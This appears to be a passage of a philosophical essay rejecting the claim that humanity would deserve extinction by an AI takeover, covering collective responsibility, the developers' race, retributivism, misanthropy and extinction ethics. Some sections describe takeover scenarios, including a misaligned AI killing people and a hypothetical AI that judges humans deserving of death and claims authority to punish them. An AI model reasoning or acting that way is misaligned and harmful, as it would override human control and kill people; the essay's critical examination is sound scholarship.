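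May and Howard McGary argue that even a loosely connected group without a procedure can be responsible for harm that comes from an attitude its members share, such as racism. A defender of the desert argument might say that people share a careless attitude towards AI, but the evidence is against this. About half of the American adults in the YouGov poll thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. People who worry may still do nothing, but they are not indifferent. The poll covered only one country, however, so it is weak evidence about the attitudes of the other 95 per cent of the world's population.

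### Held's argument about bystanders

In the desert argument, humanity is at fault for failing to act, so the closest case in philosophy is a crowd that watches a crime. In 1970 Virginia Held argued that strangers who watch an attack on a subway train can be morally responsible for not stopping it, even if they had never met and had no established way of making decisions together. Perhaps none of them could have stopped it alone, but they failed to organise themselves when they could have.

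Held attached conditions to this. The two main ones, quoted in Doan's *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*, are that the right action must be "obvious to the reasonable person" and that its expected outcome must be "clearly favorable". People must also be aware, in a moral sense, of what they are doing. If you throw a bomb through the window of a house, you are responsible for killing the person inside even if you thought nobody was home, but you are not responsible if you ring a doorbell that someone else has secretly wired to a bomb.

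Held thought that when it is obvious that people should do something but not what, the group could still be responsible for not organizing itself to decide. She suggested that this could apply to changing a political system, a much larger task than restraining an attacker.

She also held that if a random collection of people is responsible, then each of them is, though perhaps to very different degrees. The desert argument depends on this claim, but *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid 2016) gives a counterexample. Suppose an attacker on a train is stronger than any one passenger, but two could stop him. You call the police, then ask the other passengers one by one to help you. They look away, and the victim is injured. The passengers failed to act as a group, and that group includes you because the others should have acted with you, but you did nothing wrong.

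Schmid concludes that a group can be responsible without every member being to blame. In his example, the blame falls on the passengers who refused. He also thinks the failure belongs to the passengers together only if they are jointly aware of it as theirs. They can share this awareness without having a separate group mind, much as two people who catch each other's eye know that they have both seen the same thing.

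### From a subway car to eight billion people

The passengers on a train can see the attack and each other, but many of the world's eight billion people don't know that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence. Those who do know can't simply ask everyone else to help.

Held's other conditions are also hard to meet. Informed people disagree about whether there is an emergency, as the surveys of AI researchers showed. They would also disagree about whether stopping AI development would have a clearly favourable outcome. Scher and colleagues, who want an international halt, acknowledge that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets and risk leaking sensitive information. A halt may be worth these drawbacks, but reasonable people could doubt it, whereas no reasonable passenger doubts that someone should stop a strangler.

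Doan thinks this is a general problem with bystander cases. Philosophers have since imagined people watching a drowning child or a raft heading for a waterfall. In each case the bystanders had no part in creating the danger, one joint action would remove it, and the risk to them is small. Climate change is different on all three points, and so is AI. People who pay for AI systems help fund the next ones, no single action would make AI permanently safe, and a country that stopped alone could fall behind its rivals.

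He doesn't conclude that large groups are innocent. He objects to Held's condition that the solution must be obvious, because people would then escape responsibility for the hardest problems, including those that are hard partly because nobody has worked on them. He says we hold each other to account partly to get people to organise before they know the answer. This is a good reason to demand more of people now, but a weaker reason to say they would deserve punishment for not finding an answer that nobody had.

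Held's fallback argument fits AI better than her main one. People don't have to agree on the size of the risk to see that they need some way of deciding how much risk to take. If every government and company refused even to discuss the question, that would be the kind of failure she described. But the president of the United States would bear far more responsibility for it than a Peruvian bus driver, who might bear none.

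### Duties that fall on everyone together

Bill Wringe has defended the idea that humanity as a whole can have duties, which he calls global obligations. *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* addresses the objection that humanity can't have obligations because only agents can have them and humanity is not an agent. Wringe accepts that humanity is not an agent but rejects the claim that only agents can have obligations.

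He argues that the principle looks convincing because a demand makes sense only if somebody can hear it and respond. But the person who has to respond may not be the one the demand is about. If small children at a theatre ought to be quiet, their parents have to see to it. In the same way, a duty could fall on a whole population and be addressed to the individuals in it. He suggests that the German people had a duty in 1945 to bring Nazi leaders to trial, even though no German state existed to do it. Individuals could not hold a trial themselves, but they could help to build a state that would.

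His later paper adds the case of a sinking boat close to shore. Only some of the passengers can swim. If all the swimmers jump out, the crew can bring the others safely to land, but one swimmer jumping alone would make no difference. There is no time for a meeting. If the swimmers stay aboard and the others drown, the swimmers can't excuse themselves by saying they weren't an organised group, because together they could have saved everyone and each could see what to do.

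Collins considers a related argument, that a group with the potential to become an agent has a responsibility to become one. She replies that if becoming an agent is an action, the group would already have to be an agent to do it. If it isn't an action, it merely happens to the group, so the group can't be responsible for it. Wringe answers that individuals create a new group agent through their own actions, as when several people found a company. Collins could accept that and still say that those individuals, not the group, have the responsibility to do it. If I owe you $10, I need your cooperation to hand it over, but that doesn't mean you and I owe the $10 together.

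Both views can support a duty on individuals to help organise a response, so they differ less in practice than in theory. They disagree about whether humanity itself has a further duty. Schwenkenbecher (2013) takes a position between them. According to Wringe, she accepts that some unorganised groups have duties but denies that humanity does, because its members can't coordinate well enough. The example of the swimmers supports her view as much as Wringe's, since the swimmers are few, close together and facing the same danger.

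Even if Wringe is right, the subject premise does not follow. The global obligations he argues for are forward-looking, meaning they concern what people ought to bring about. He takes no firm view on whether his argument extends to backward-looking responsibility, which involves blame for what has already happened. Humanity could have a duty to make AI safe without being at fault for the danger, just as a lifeguard has a duty to rescue a swimmer caught in a current that is nobody's fault.

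An unfulfilled duty warrants blame only if somebody failed without an excuse. By Wringe's own reasoning, a demand on humanity has to reach individuals who can respond to it. It seems natural to treat blame the same way and direct it at the individuals who didn't do their part. That gives no grounds for blaming the others.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has suggested another use for blame. We sometimes blame those who are not yet responsible so that they become responsible, as parents do when they scold a child slightly too young to know better. Blaming humanity in this way might make sense today if it encouraged governments to cooperate, but it would serve no purpose after extinction, because nobody would be left to improve.

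### Who built, who warned and who had no say

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, have built the most advanced AI systems. Leaders of these companies were among those who warned about the systems, so those leaders could not later claim to have been unaware of the danger. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI as calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced AI, has called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. The heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

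Other people objected to the work itself. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely. People inside the field also objected, in the 2026 letter from research staff at AI companies and in the survey that Sandle reported.

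These efforts have not produced an agreement, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the halt they propose does not yet exist. But it is hard to describe humanity as a single culprit that ignored the warnings, because human beings also issued them. Even a hundred thousand signatures would represent only one person in 80,000, and most of the rest never had a chance to vote on whether anybody should build superintelligence.

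### How to divide the blame

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out the philosopher Joel Feinberg's four ways of holding a group responsible:

- The whole group is liable although some members did nothing wrong.
- Every member is at fault, whether or not each one's fault contributed to the harm.
- Every member is at fault and contributed to the harm.
- The fault belongs to the group and can't be divided among its members.

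A country that pays compensation for a war out of taxes is an example of the first. Citizens who opposed the war also pay, and they may have good reason to accept this, but paying doesn't make them guilty. The second covers cases where luck determines whose risk causes harm. If every household in a dry valley leaves its bonfire unattended and one fire destroys a village, many people would blame all the households. This could apply to AI developers who all take the same risk, even if only one of them happens to build the system that takes over. It couldn't apply to all of humanity, because most people have never taken such a risk.

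Feinberg thought we should also consider how much initiative each person took, how important their task was and how much authority they had. A chief executive who orders a dangerous training run would then deserve far more blame than a technician who replaces a broken fan in the data centre. Narveson adds that people are less responsible when they can't choose whether to join or leave a group. People don't choose to be born human, and they can't leave the species while they are alive.

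Climate change has led philosophers to look for ways to assign responsibility without treating humanity as an agent. Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, denies that an unorganised group can have obligations but argues that people in it can still be to blame. They can be responsible as individuals, as members of organisations such as states and companies, or as participants in an unorganised group such as consumers. No individual is responsible for climate change as such, though a person can be responsible for increasing the risk of serious harm.

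By this approach, an AI researcher might bear some blame for her own work and for her part in her company's decisions. An American voter might share the blame for what his government fails to do. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot adds very slightly to the demand for better ones. Hormio puts the most weight on shared responsibility within organisations, especially for people in key positions, and argues that institutions that can process a lot of information have a greater duty than individuals to know about the danger. Since a few hundred executives and officials make many of the important decisions about AI, a fair division of blame would be very uneven. Even if a hundred million people deserved some blame, they would be only about one in eighty of those who would die.

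The philosopher Karl Jaspers came closer to blaming everyone. Writing about German guilt after the Second World War, he argued that people are bound together as human beings, which makes each of us responsible for every injustice in the world, especially for crimes committed in our presence or with our knowledge. Critics object that this separates responsibility from control. His standard is very demanding, but he made guilt conditional on failing to do whatever one can to prevent such crimes. A person who did everything she could would meet this standard, as would the passenger who asked everyone on the train for help.

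### The race as an excuse

The people most responsible have an excuse of their own, that they are caught in a race. Scher and colleagues report that Musk takes part because he believes the race would happen without him. They call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off.

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to build a dangerous system or pause. The scores below show how good each result is for company A, and company B's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

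| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **A builds** | 4 | 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by building and 3 by pausing. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both build and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

But a company that believes its own warnings that the system might kill everyone should not see building it alone as the best result. Suppose A's score for building while B pauses is 2 instead of 4. A now prefers to pause if B does, and will build only because it fears that B won't. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause, so each company needs a reason to trust the other to pause.

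Scher and colleagues propose an agreement meant to solve the problem of trust. It would ban the largest training runs and require approval for medium-sized ones. Inspectors would check that any group of more than 16 H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, is in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about half a million dollars, so the rule would not affect ordinary computer users. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

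These estimates support a company's claim that it can't end the race alone, but they don't excuse it for making no effort to end the race with others. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith argued that German soldiers in 1940 could not have launched a coup against Hitler, because they had good reason to distrust each other and so couldn't coordinate. Wringe replies that if each had tried in the right way, they would have stopped him. If we excuse the soldiers, he says, we might be thinking of their fear, or of what would have happened to them if someone had betrayed the plan. The head of an AI company who publicly proposes a joint pause takes a real risk of losing money, customers and perhaps his job, but he won't be killed for it.

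Wringe also warns that if a group had no duty to do what its members believed impossible, anyone could reduce the group's duties by spreading pessimism. An executive who keeps telling everyone that no pause could work makes a pause less likely, so he can't use its unlikelihood as a defence.

Held's argument applies much better to the developers than to humanity. They are few, they know each other, and some of them have announced the danger themselves. Halpern's formula gave each of two racing companies a blame score of zero, even though together they could remove the whole risk. Treating the companies as bystanders who failed to organise accounts for the shared blame that the formula leaves out. Developers might still dispute that a pause is obviously right, so the charge easiest to defend would be that they did not seriously try to set up a way of deciding together. The same charge could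 apply to governments, which are already organised and have experience of negotiating treaties.

### People who cannot be at fault

Some people could not be at fault for a takeover on any of these views. Collins says that children can't process moral reasons and so can't be blameworthy. This seems too sweeping, since it includes thoughtful fifteen-year-olds, but it is clearly true of infants. Wringe's "global collective" includes only rational agents, so babies don't share even the duties he places on everyone together. About 130 million babies are born each year, so some people would be only a few hours old at the time of any takeover.

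People with the most severe intellectual disabilities are in the same position. Others can reason well but have never heard of AI, including members of isolated groups in the Amazon. They are as unaware of the danger as Held's visitor, who rings a doorbell without knowing about the bomb, but unlike the visitor, they have done nothing to bring it about. People who understood the danger and did all they could about it can be at fault only if people inherit guilt from their species, which would also make the passenger who begged the others for help guilty.

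The claim that every human being would be at fault is false if even one person is innocent, and hundreds of millions would be. Even Jaspers, who assigned guilt more widely than almost anyone, blamed people for failing to do what they could, and a newborn can do nothing about AI. A defender could argue instead that humanity is guilty as a group, but would then need to explain how a group with no way of making decisions can be to blame.

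## Whether extinction could be a fitting penalty

Even if humanity would be at fault for letting a takeover happen, the desert argument still depends on its penalty premise, that humanity would deserve extinction for this fault.

Retributivism best supports such a claim, and it comes in two forms. Positive retributivism holds that the guilty ought to suffer in proportion to their wrong. Negative retributivism only forbids punishing people who don't deserve it and punishing the guilty more than they deserve. Many people accept only the negative form. For example, a judge who thinks that prisons exist purely to prevent crime can still refuse to jail a thief's innocent brother, even if jailing him would deter other thieves.

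The desert argument needs the controversial positive form of retributivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice*, philosophers long dismissed retributivism as a relic of superstition. It has since regained much support, but critics still call it barbaric and morally repugnant. Some also distrust the motives behind it, which may include resentment, cruelty and self-deception. The same motives may lie behind the wish to see all of humanity punished, though a claim can be true even if people make it for bad reasons.

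### The innocent among the guilty

Negative retributivism holds that it is wrong to punish the innocent. This is enough to rule out extinction as a penalty, because extinction would kill the innocent along with the guilty.

Armies sometimes accept civilian deaths as a side effect of attacking a legitimate target. A commander has to justify those deaths by the good that the attack does, such as ending an invasion, and show that there was no less harmful way to achieve it. If extinction is only a penalty, it does no further good, so the deaths of innocent people can't be justified in this way. Anyone who compares them to civilian deaths in war also concedes that the innocent don't deserve to die, so humanity as a whole would not get what it deserved.

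Positive retributivism doesn't remove the difficulty, because it gives a reason to punish the guilty that other reasons can outweigh. Rosebury argues in *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* that even if we define justice in a retributivist way, a just punishment may be morally wrong. Someone could therefore believe that the most reckless developers deserve to die but that killing them would be wrong, particularly if it meant killing everyone else.

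*The Enduring Pertinence of the Basic Principle of Retribution* argues that proportionality and the requirement of a guilty mind are limits we place on retribution for other reasons, not part of retribution itself. For example, the law moderates "an eye for an eye" partly because it ought to stand against cruelty. If this is right, the defender could reply that pure retribution might not rule out an excessive penalty. But we would still have good reasons for the limits, since without them we could also punish Held's visitor for ringing the wired doorbell.

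### How severe a penalty carelessness deserves

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* describes punishments ranging from fines and community service to execution. How severe a penalty should be depends on the wrongdoer's state of mind as well as the harm. In England, murder carries a compulsory life sentence, while causing death by careless driving carries a maximum of five years in prison, although the victim dies in both cases.

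Hardly anyone who builds AI intends it to take over the world. The builders' fault is usually recklessness or negligence, and most other people's is much smaller, such as paying for a chatbot or ignoring AI when they vote. Even a legal system that executes murderers would not normally execute people for any of these.

In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that a state may execute someone who did not intend to kill, if he played a major part in the crime and showed reckless indifference to human life. The case concerned two brothers who had brought guns into a prison to help their father escape. He and another prisoner later murdered a family of four. Someone who thinks extinction could be a fitting penalty could argue that a developer who expects a 10 per cent chance of extinction and carries on shows at least as much indifference. That may be a fair comparison for a few people. But the brothers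 had joined a violent crime, and the court required a judgement about what each defendant had done, so the ruling does not support punishing everyone for what a few developers did.

The defender could also argue from the scale of the harm that if recklessness that kills four people can deserve death, recklessness that kills eight billion surely can. But the people punished would be the same eight billion who were killed by the recklessness.

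Suppose six climbers all agree to cross a dangerous slope to save an hour. If they fall, they were foolish, but they risked only their own lives, and few people would say they deserved to die. Now suppose one climber chose the slope and lied to the other five about the danger. His wrong is much more serious, because he endangered the lives of people who hadn't agreed to the risk. He might deserve a severe penalty, but the other five clearly don't.

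With AI, too, the gamble is a very serious wrong mainly because some people impose it on others, who don't deserve to die for it. If everyone had knowingly shared in the gamble, no one would be innocent, but the wrong would also be smaller, though it could still be serious if it endangered animals or future generations. A defender of extinction as a fitting penalty will therefore find it hard to describe a realistic case in which the wrong is very grave and no one is innocent.

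### Whether a disaster can be a penalty

Suppose a man drives at twice the speed limit on a wet road with his young daughter in the back seat, and the car hits a tree, killing them both. People might say that he had only himself to blame, and a harsh person might say that he got what he deserved, but nobody would say that his daughter did.

Even the father probably did not receive a penalty. Bennett and Brownlee, in *Punishment*, define punishment as a burden that someone with the relevant powers deliberately imposes in response to conduct they regard as wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* adds that the punisher intends the burden to express disapproval and claims the authority to impose it. Nobody imposed the crash on the father, and the tree would also have killed a careful driver who skidded at the same speed while taking an injured passenger to hospital.

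We sometimes treat the results of carelessness as though they were a penalty. Under German law, a court can decide not to punish an offender if the consequences he has suffered are so serious that a penalty would clearly be inappropriate. If the father had survived and his daughter had not, many people would think he had suffered enough. But the German rule doesn't apply to offences that would earn more than a year in prison. It is also a reason to add no further punishment, not a judgment that the daughter's death was the correct sentence for speeding.

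A defender could reasonably reply that the desert argument doesn't depend on punishment in this strict sense. Someone can deserve to suffer even if nobody is there to punish him, and some people feel satisfaction when a cruel man dies in an accident. The lack of a punisher therefore doesn't refute the penalty premise. But a disaster is a very unreliable way to give people what they deserve, because its effects don't depend on their guilt. The father's speeding might have earned him a large fine and a driving ban, but the crash killed both him and his daughter.

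### Whether an AI could punish humanity

An AI that killed people to make paperclips from their atoms would also kill a population that had spent decades trying to make AI safe. The killing would therefore not be a response to anyone's wrongdoing, and so would not be a punishment.

A different AI might kill people because of a wrong they had done. It could learn from human writing that people have committed terrible crimes and conclude that they deserve to die. It would then meet most of the definition, and it could also claim the authority to punish. Some of the killers in Critch and Tsimerman's stories reason this way when they set out to avenge past genocides. But claiming that authority would not give it to the AI. If the AI seized power and then punished people for failing to stop it, it would be punishing the victims of its own wrong.

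The purpose of the punishment would also be hard to identify. According to Bennett and Brownlee, punishers normally mean to communicate that they condemn the wrong. An execution can communicate this to the victim's family and the public, but extinction would leave no human being to understand the message.

### Punishing the species and sparing its members

The best reply to these objections is that extinction is a penalty for the species and not for its members. On this view, humanity is guilty as a group, so the group loses its existence. The deaths of innocent people are a terrible consequence of that penalty, but not a punishment of those people.

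There are precedents for ending the existence of a guilty group. In February 1947 the Allied powers formally abolished the state of Prussia, which they blamed for German militarism. The law dissolved Prussia's government but killed nobody. In 2002 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after an American jury convicted it of obstructing justice. Most of its 28,000 employees in the United States had done nothing wrong but lost their jobs. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, the firm had almost disappeared.

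The Arthur Andersen case shows that people will tolerate some harm to innocent members when they punish a group, because the harm is limited. An innocent accountant can find another job, and a Prussian could become a citizen of another state. If dissolving a company required killing its staff, no court would order it, however guilty the company was.

A company or a state is also separate from its members in a way that a species is not. A court can take away its legal existence, property and offices and leave its members alive. Humanity has nothing similar to take away, because it exists only as long as human beings are alive. The species could end without anyone being killed if everybody stopped having children, but an AI that turned the Earth's surface into data centres would kill people.

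A defender might do better to propose a lesser penalty than extinction. A drunk driver can lose his licence, and a dishonest director can lose the right to run a company. If people had proved that they could not manage dangerous technology, perhaps they would deserve to lose control of it and live like Butler's horses and dogs. This penalty would be much closer to proportionate, but it would still affect the innocent, including children born centuries later if the takeover lasted. Courts can return a driving licence, but people might have no way to regain control once it had passed to the technology itself.

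### Condemning humanity without sentencing it

A few philosophers have argued in detail that humanity is morally bad. Their position, philosophical misanthropy, is the closest thing in the literature to a developed case for the desert argument. But its best-known versions don't conclude that humanity should be punished with extinction.

David Cooper, who defended the idea of group responsibility in 1968, bases his verdict on humanity in *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018) on how people treat animals, billions of which suffer and die on farms every year. He finds greed, callousness and wilful ignorance in this treatment, among other vices, most of which animals don't share. Kidd explains in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy* (2021) that a list of vices isn't enough to support such a verdict, because a critic can blame them on unusual people, such as psychopaths, or unusual conditions, such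 as civil war. Cooper therefore argues that the vices exist almost everywhere and are entrenched in how people organise their lives. Meat production fits this description well, since it depends on ordinary shoppers and normal business practices.

Cooper doubts that humanity will improve much or that any one person could do much about it, but he doesn't conclude that people should die. He recommends a quiet life focused on "what one can sensibly hope to achieve oneself", which can include relieving the suffering of some animals.

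Kidd agrees with Cooper's verdict and asks how someone who accepts it might live. He describes four common responses, the first two of which come from Immanuel Kant:

- **The Enemy** hates humanity and wants to harm it, or looks forward to its destruction. Kidd mentions an online group for misanthropes in which people ask where a giant meteor is when you need one.
- **The Fugitive** avoids other people, for fear of being harmed or corrupted by them. Some religious hermits live in this way.
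- **The Activist** tries to reform humanity. Confucius taught students, advised rulers and tried to restore old rituals, though he often despaired of succeeding.
- **The Quietist** accepts that humanity won't change and tries to live decently within it. Kidd's example is the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi, who avoided political office and kept a few trusted friends.

Of the four kinds of misanthrope, only the Enemy welcomes extinction. All four share the same low opinion of humanity, so that opinion alone can't explain why the Enemy wants people dead. He must also feel hatred or hold some further belief. Kidd adds in *Philosophical Misanthropy* that misanthropes often move painfully between these responses, as when Confucius wanted to give up and then returned to his work. He also stresses that misanthropes judge humanity collectively, so they can still admire and even love particular people.

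Norlock (2021), in *Misanthropy and Misanthropes*, likewise accepts a negative verdict on humanity but denies that it amounts to blaming individuals. She draws on the philosopher Claudia Card, who defined evils as foreseeable, intolerable harms that result from inexcusable wrongs. An institution can cause such harms through its normal operation, even if no one in it is malicious. Card thought that we should pay less attention to evil characters and more to the people who suffer. Their suffering is a strong reason not to treat the verdict as a death sentence. Slavery and genocide are among the best evidence against humanity, but a penalty that fell on all of humanity would also fall on the survivors of these crimes.

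### Svoboda's argument

The version closest to the argument about AI is in Svoboda's *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy* (2022). Svoboda imagines a space probe finding a distant planet where one intelligent species is destroying the conditions for complex life, including its own. Its members understand the danger and could prevent it with substantial but manageable sacrifices. The powerful ones prefer short-term benefits, most of the others don't care much, and protesters are dismissed as cranks. Svoboda thinks we would judge this species very harshly and should judge ourselves the same way.

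Svoboda has climate change and mass extinction in mind, but a reader could easily apply his argument to AI. It would fit less well, because experts disagree much more about the danger of AI and about what would prevent it. Even if it fit exactly, its conclusion would be that humanity deserves moral condemnation, not that it deserves to die.

Svoboda's main argument begins with human atrocities such as genocide, slavery and factory farming. He argues that a great many people have committed or enabled them, and that many people don't seriously try to be moral. He answers the objection that people have also done a great deal of good with his Asymmetry Thesis, that a morally bad feature counts for significantly more than a morally good one, other things being equal. For example, we condemn a man who repeatedly abuses children even if his charity has saved many lives. Similarly, a painting with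 a slash across 5 per cent of the canvas has lost much more than 5 per cent of its value.

The thesis is plausible for a single person, because nobody earns the right to commit a murder by saving lives. It is less convincing for a whole species, because the people who commit atrocities are often not the ones who risk their lives to stop them. A nurse is no worse a person because a stranger in her city has killed someone. Svoboda would answer that most ordinary people do take part in serious wrongs, if only by buying cheap meat. That argument extends guilt to many more people, but not to infants.

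Even if the thesis is right, it concerns how we should judge someone overall, and courts don't sentence people on that basis. If the charitable man went to prison, it would be for what he did to the children, and the judge would not add ten years because he was a bad man on balance. Similarly, humanity could be morally bad without deserving any penalty. Svoboda writes that his purpose is not "to condemn specific individuals or apportion blame".

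His views on how to live are stranger than Cooper's. He thinks a world without people would be better, because it would contain no atrocities, and that we can reasonably hope for such a world. He lists several ways it might come about, including a powerful AI deciding to remove us. But he rejects the hope that people will die off, and says nobody should celebrate the process, especially if it involves injustice. This is a fine distinction, since a world without people can only come about if people die. It makes more sense if he is thinking of people who choose not to have children and then die naturally, and he does argue that there are strong moral reasons not to have children.

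In the meantime, Svoboda believes that people have a duty to make the world less bad. Three degrees of warming would cause less suffering than five, so the lower figure is worth working for even if both are disasters. He also recommends comedy, as an honest way to describe a ridiculous species and as a relief from thinking about it.

### Repair instead of retribution

Svoboda's duty to reduce harm suggests another response to wrongdoing. Defenders of retributivism often argue that it justifies punishment better than theories based on good consequences do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this assumes no third approach is better than both. One possibility is repair, in which wrongdoers make up for the harm as far as they can. If a factory poisons a river, its owners can clean the water, compensate the people downstream and change how the factory works, whereas killing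 the owners would do none of these things.

Repair requires the wrongdoers, or somebody acting for them, to be alive. It also depends on what the victims need, which retribution can easily ignore. Even if humanity owes something to the animals on its farms, human extinction caused by a misaligned AI is unlikely to bring them justice. If everyone died tomorrow, chickens in closed sheds would soon die too, once the ventilation and water failed. An AI that covered the planet with power plants would destroy forests and oceans along with cities.

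For AI developers, repair would mostly mean reducing the danger they had created. They could stop the riskiest work, open their laboratories to inspectors and pay for research into making existing systems safe. Governments could compel them to do this and punish individuals who had lied about the risks. Such penalties would fall on the people who deserved them, in proportion to what they had done.

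A penalty doesn't become fitting just because nothing else can be done. This holds even if a successful takeover made repair impossible and left retribution as the only response, as a defender of the penalty could argue. A murderer can't bring back his victim either, and we don't conclude from this that his whole family should die.

Svoboda's pessimism raises a different worry, that people will never stop committing atrocities. If so, their disappearance would prevent a great deal of harm. That would be a reason to accept extinction even if nobody deserved it.

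## Other reasons given for accepting human extinction

Of the six arguments in *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, only retributivism depends on what people deserve. The other five are that being born harms people, that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, that future technology could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, that future humans might destroy inhabited planets, and that humans are ruining the Earth's environment. These don't depend on guilt. If birth harms people, it harms good people too, and well-meaning people can ruin an environment by accident. Refuting retributivism therefore leaves the other five unanswered, and accepting one of them adds no reason to think humanity deserves to die.

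### Dying out and being gone

The philosopher Émile Torres has developed a framework for such arguments and applied it to a superintelligence that kills everyone. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state of no humans existing. This is like the difference between dying and being dead. Someone might dread a painful death but not mind no longer existing, while someone else might dread both.

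Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres calls this the consensus view. People who hold an equivalence view think there is nothing more to say, so Being Extinct is neither good nor bad. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is bad as well, because of everything that humanity would have gone on to do and enjoy. Pro-extinctionists think that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. These views give different verdicts on what an AI might do:

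| View | An AI persuades everyone to stop having children | An AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, if nobody suffers or acts under pressure | Very bad, because of the suffering and the deaths |
| Further-loss | Very bad, because of what the future would have held | Very bad for both reasons |
| Pro-extinction | Good, or at least better than survival | The killing is very bad, but the world afterwards is better |

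All three views condemn the killing. A few fringe groups do call for the murder of everyone, but most pro-extinctionists explicitly forbid it.

People who hold an equivalence view would disagree about a sudden and painless extinction. Epicurus thought that death can't harm the person who dies, because she no longer exists, and anyone who agrees with him would find little wrong with such an extinction. Most people, however, think that death harms a healthy thirty-year-old by taking away the next fifty years. If people saw extinction coming, they would also suffer in a way that the victims of other disasters do not, because they couldn't take comfort in the thought that their children would live on or that others would finish their work.

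Torres mostly holds an equivalence view. Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, replies that Torres's reasoning goes wrong at several points, but the distinctions are useful whichever view is right.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war.

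If only deaths count, he was wrong. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, 99 times as many as the additional 80 million killed by the second. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could rebuild. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a constant population and lives of 100 years, about 500 trillion people would still be born. With eight billion people alive at a time, the figure is 800 trillion, or ten million future people for each of those 80 million survivors.

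Some utilitarians consider human extinction an enormous loss because they think outcomes are better when they contain more total well-being. Others reply that people who never exist can't miss anything. A couple who decide against a third child wrong nobody, and it is hard to see why the same decision would become wrong if everyone made it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick disagreed, and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

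Someone can regret the end of humanity without counting the people who might have lived. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) describes philosophers who see humanity as a valuable thing that already exists and that we have reason to conserve, just as people want to save an old cathedral without wanting to build as many cathedrals as possible. Others would mourn the end of music, jokes and friendship, or the loss of the only creatures that we know of that can act for moral reasons.

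The argument from future people also assumes that their lives will be good on the whole. As Mogensen points out, Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. A pessimist who expected ten million years of misery could use Sagan's figures to argue for extinction.

### Benatar's argument against being born

David Benatar is that kind of pessimist. He thinks coming into existence is always a harm, because of an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. If a person exists, her pains are bad and her pleasures are good. If she never exists, the absence of her pains is good, although nobody enjoys it, but the absence of her pleasures is not bad, because nobody misses them. Never existing therefore has an advantage and no drawback. By this reasoning, coming into existence harms even a person who has a long and happy life with a single toothache.

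The asymmetry would explain the common belief that people have a duty not to create a child who would live in agony but no duty to create a happy one. But Benatar seems to apply different standards to the two absences. If absent pleasures aren't bad because nobody misses them, then absent pains shouldn't be good, because nobody feels relief. Without the asymmetry, a life's pleasures can outweigh its pains, and the question is how good most lives are. According to Daily Philosophy, Todd May thinks that life is better than Benatar believes, although he accepts that war, slavery and insecurity make many lives awful.

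Even if Benatar were right about birth, his view would not support an AI that killed everyone. He distinguishes a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, from a "killing-extinction", and accepts only the first. A life that wasn't worth starting can still be worth continuing, and the person living it usually wants to go on living. He even thinks creating some new people might be justified so that the last generations do not suffer too much. If all births stopped at once, the last people would grow old with nobody to farm the land or nurse them.

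Many people who prioritize reducing suffering reject extinction altogether. Commenters on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* note that wild animals would go on suffering after humans were gone, and ask who would help them. New species that suffer even more might also evolve.

### May's argument from animals

In his Gulf News essay, May tentatively argues that human extinction would be a tragedy but might also be a good thing. He thinks it might be good because people inflict immense suffering on animals through factory farming, climate change and the spread of human settlement. He thinks it would be tragic because people also create art and science and can feel wonder at the world. He leaves open whether humans deserve to die out.

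To weigh great art against animal suffering, May asks how many innocent people it would be right to sacrifice to save the works of Shakespeare. He thinks even one would be too many. Similarly, if a terrorist planted a bomb in the Louvre, hardly anyone would rescue the paintings before the visitors. If great art isn't worth one human life, he reasons, it can't be worth the suffering of so many animals, unless animals matter vastly less than people do.

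May's comparison puts too little on the human side, because extinction would end ordinary happiness, such as family meals, jokes and falling in love, as well as Shakespeare. Rescuers in the Louvre choose the visitors over the paintings partly because the visitors have years of such happiness ahead of them. May could answer that those visitors already exist, while future people have no lives to lose. He would then have to reject the argument from future people, which many who share his concern for animals would accept.

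People could also remedy the harm less drastically, because it comes from what they do. They could end it by closing factory farms and protecting forests, or reduce it by having fewer children. May agrees that this is possible but doubts that it will happen. In Daily Philosophy, Ian James Kidd reads him as concluding that extinction might be better if people can't learn to live less destructively.

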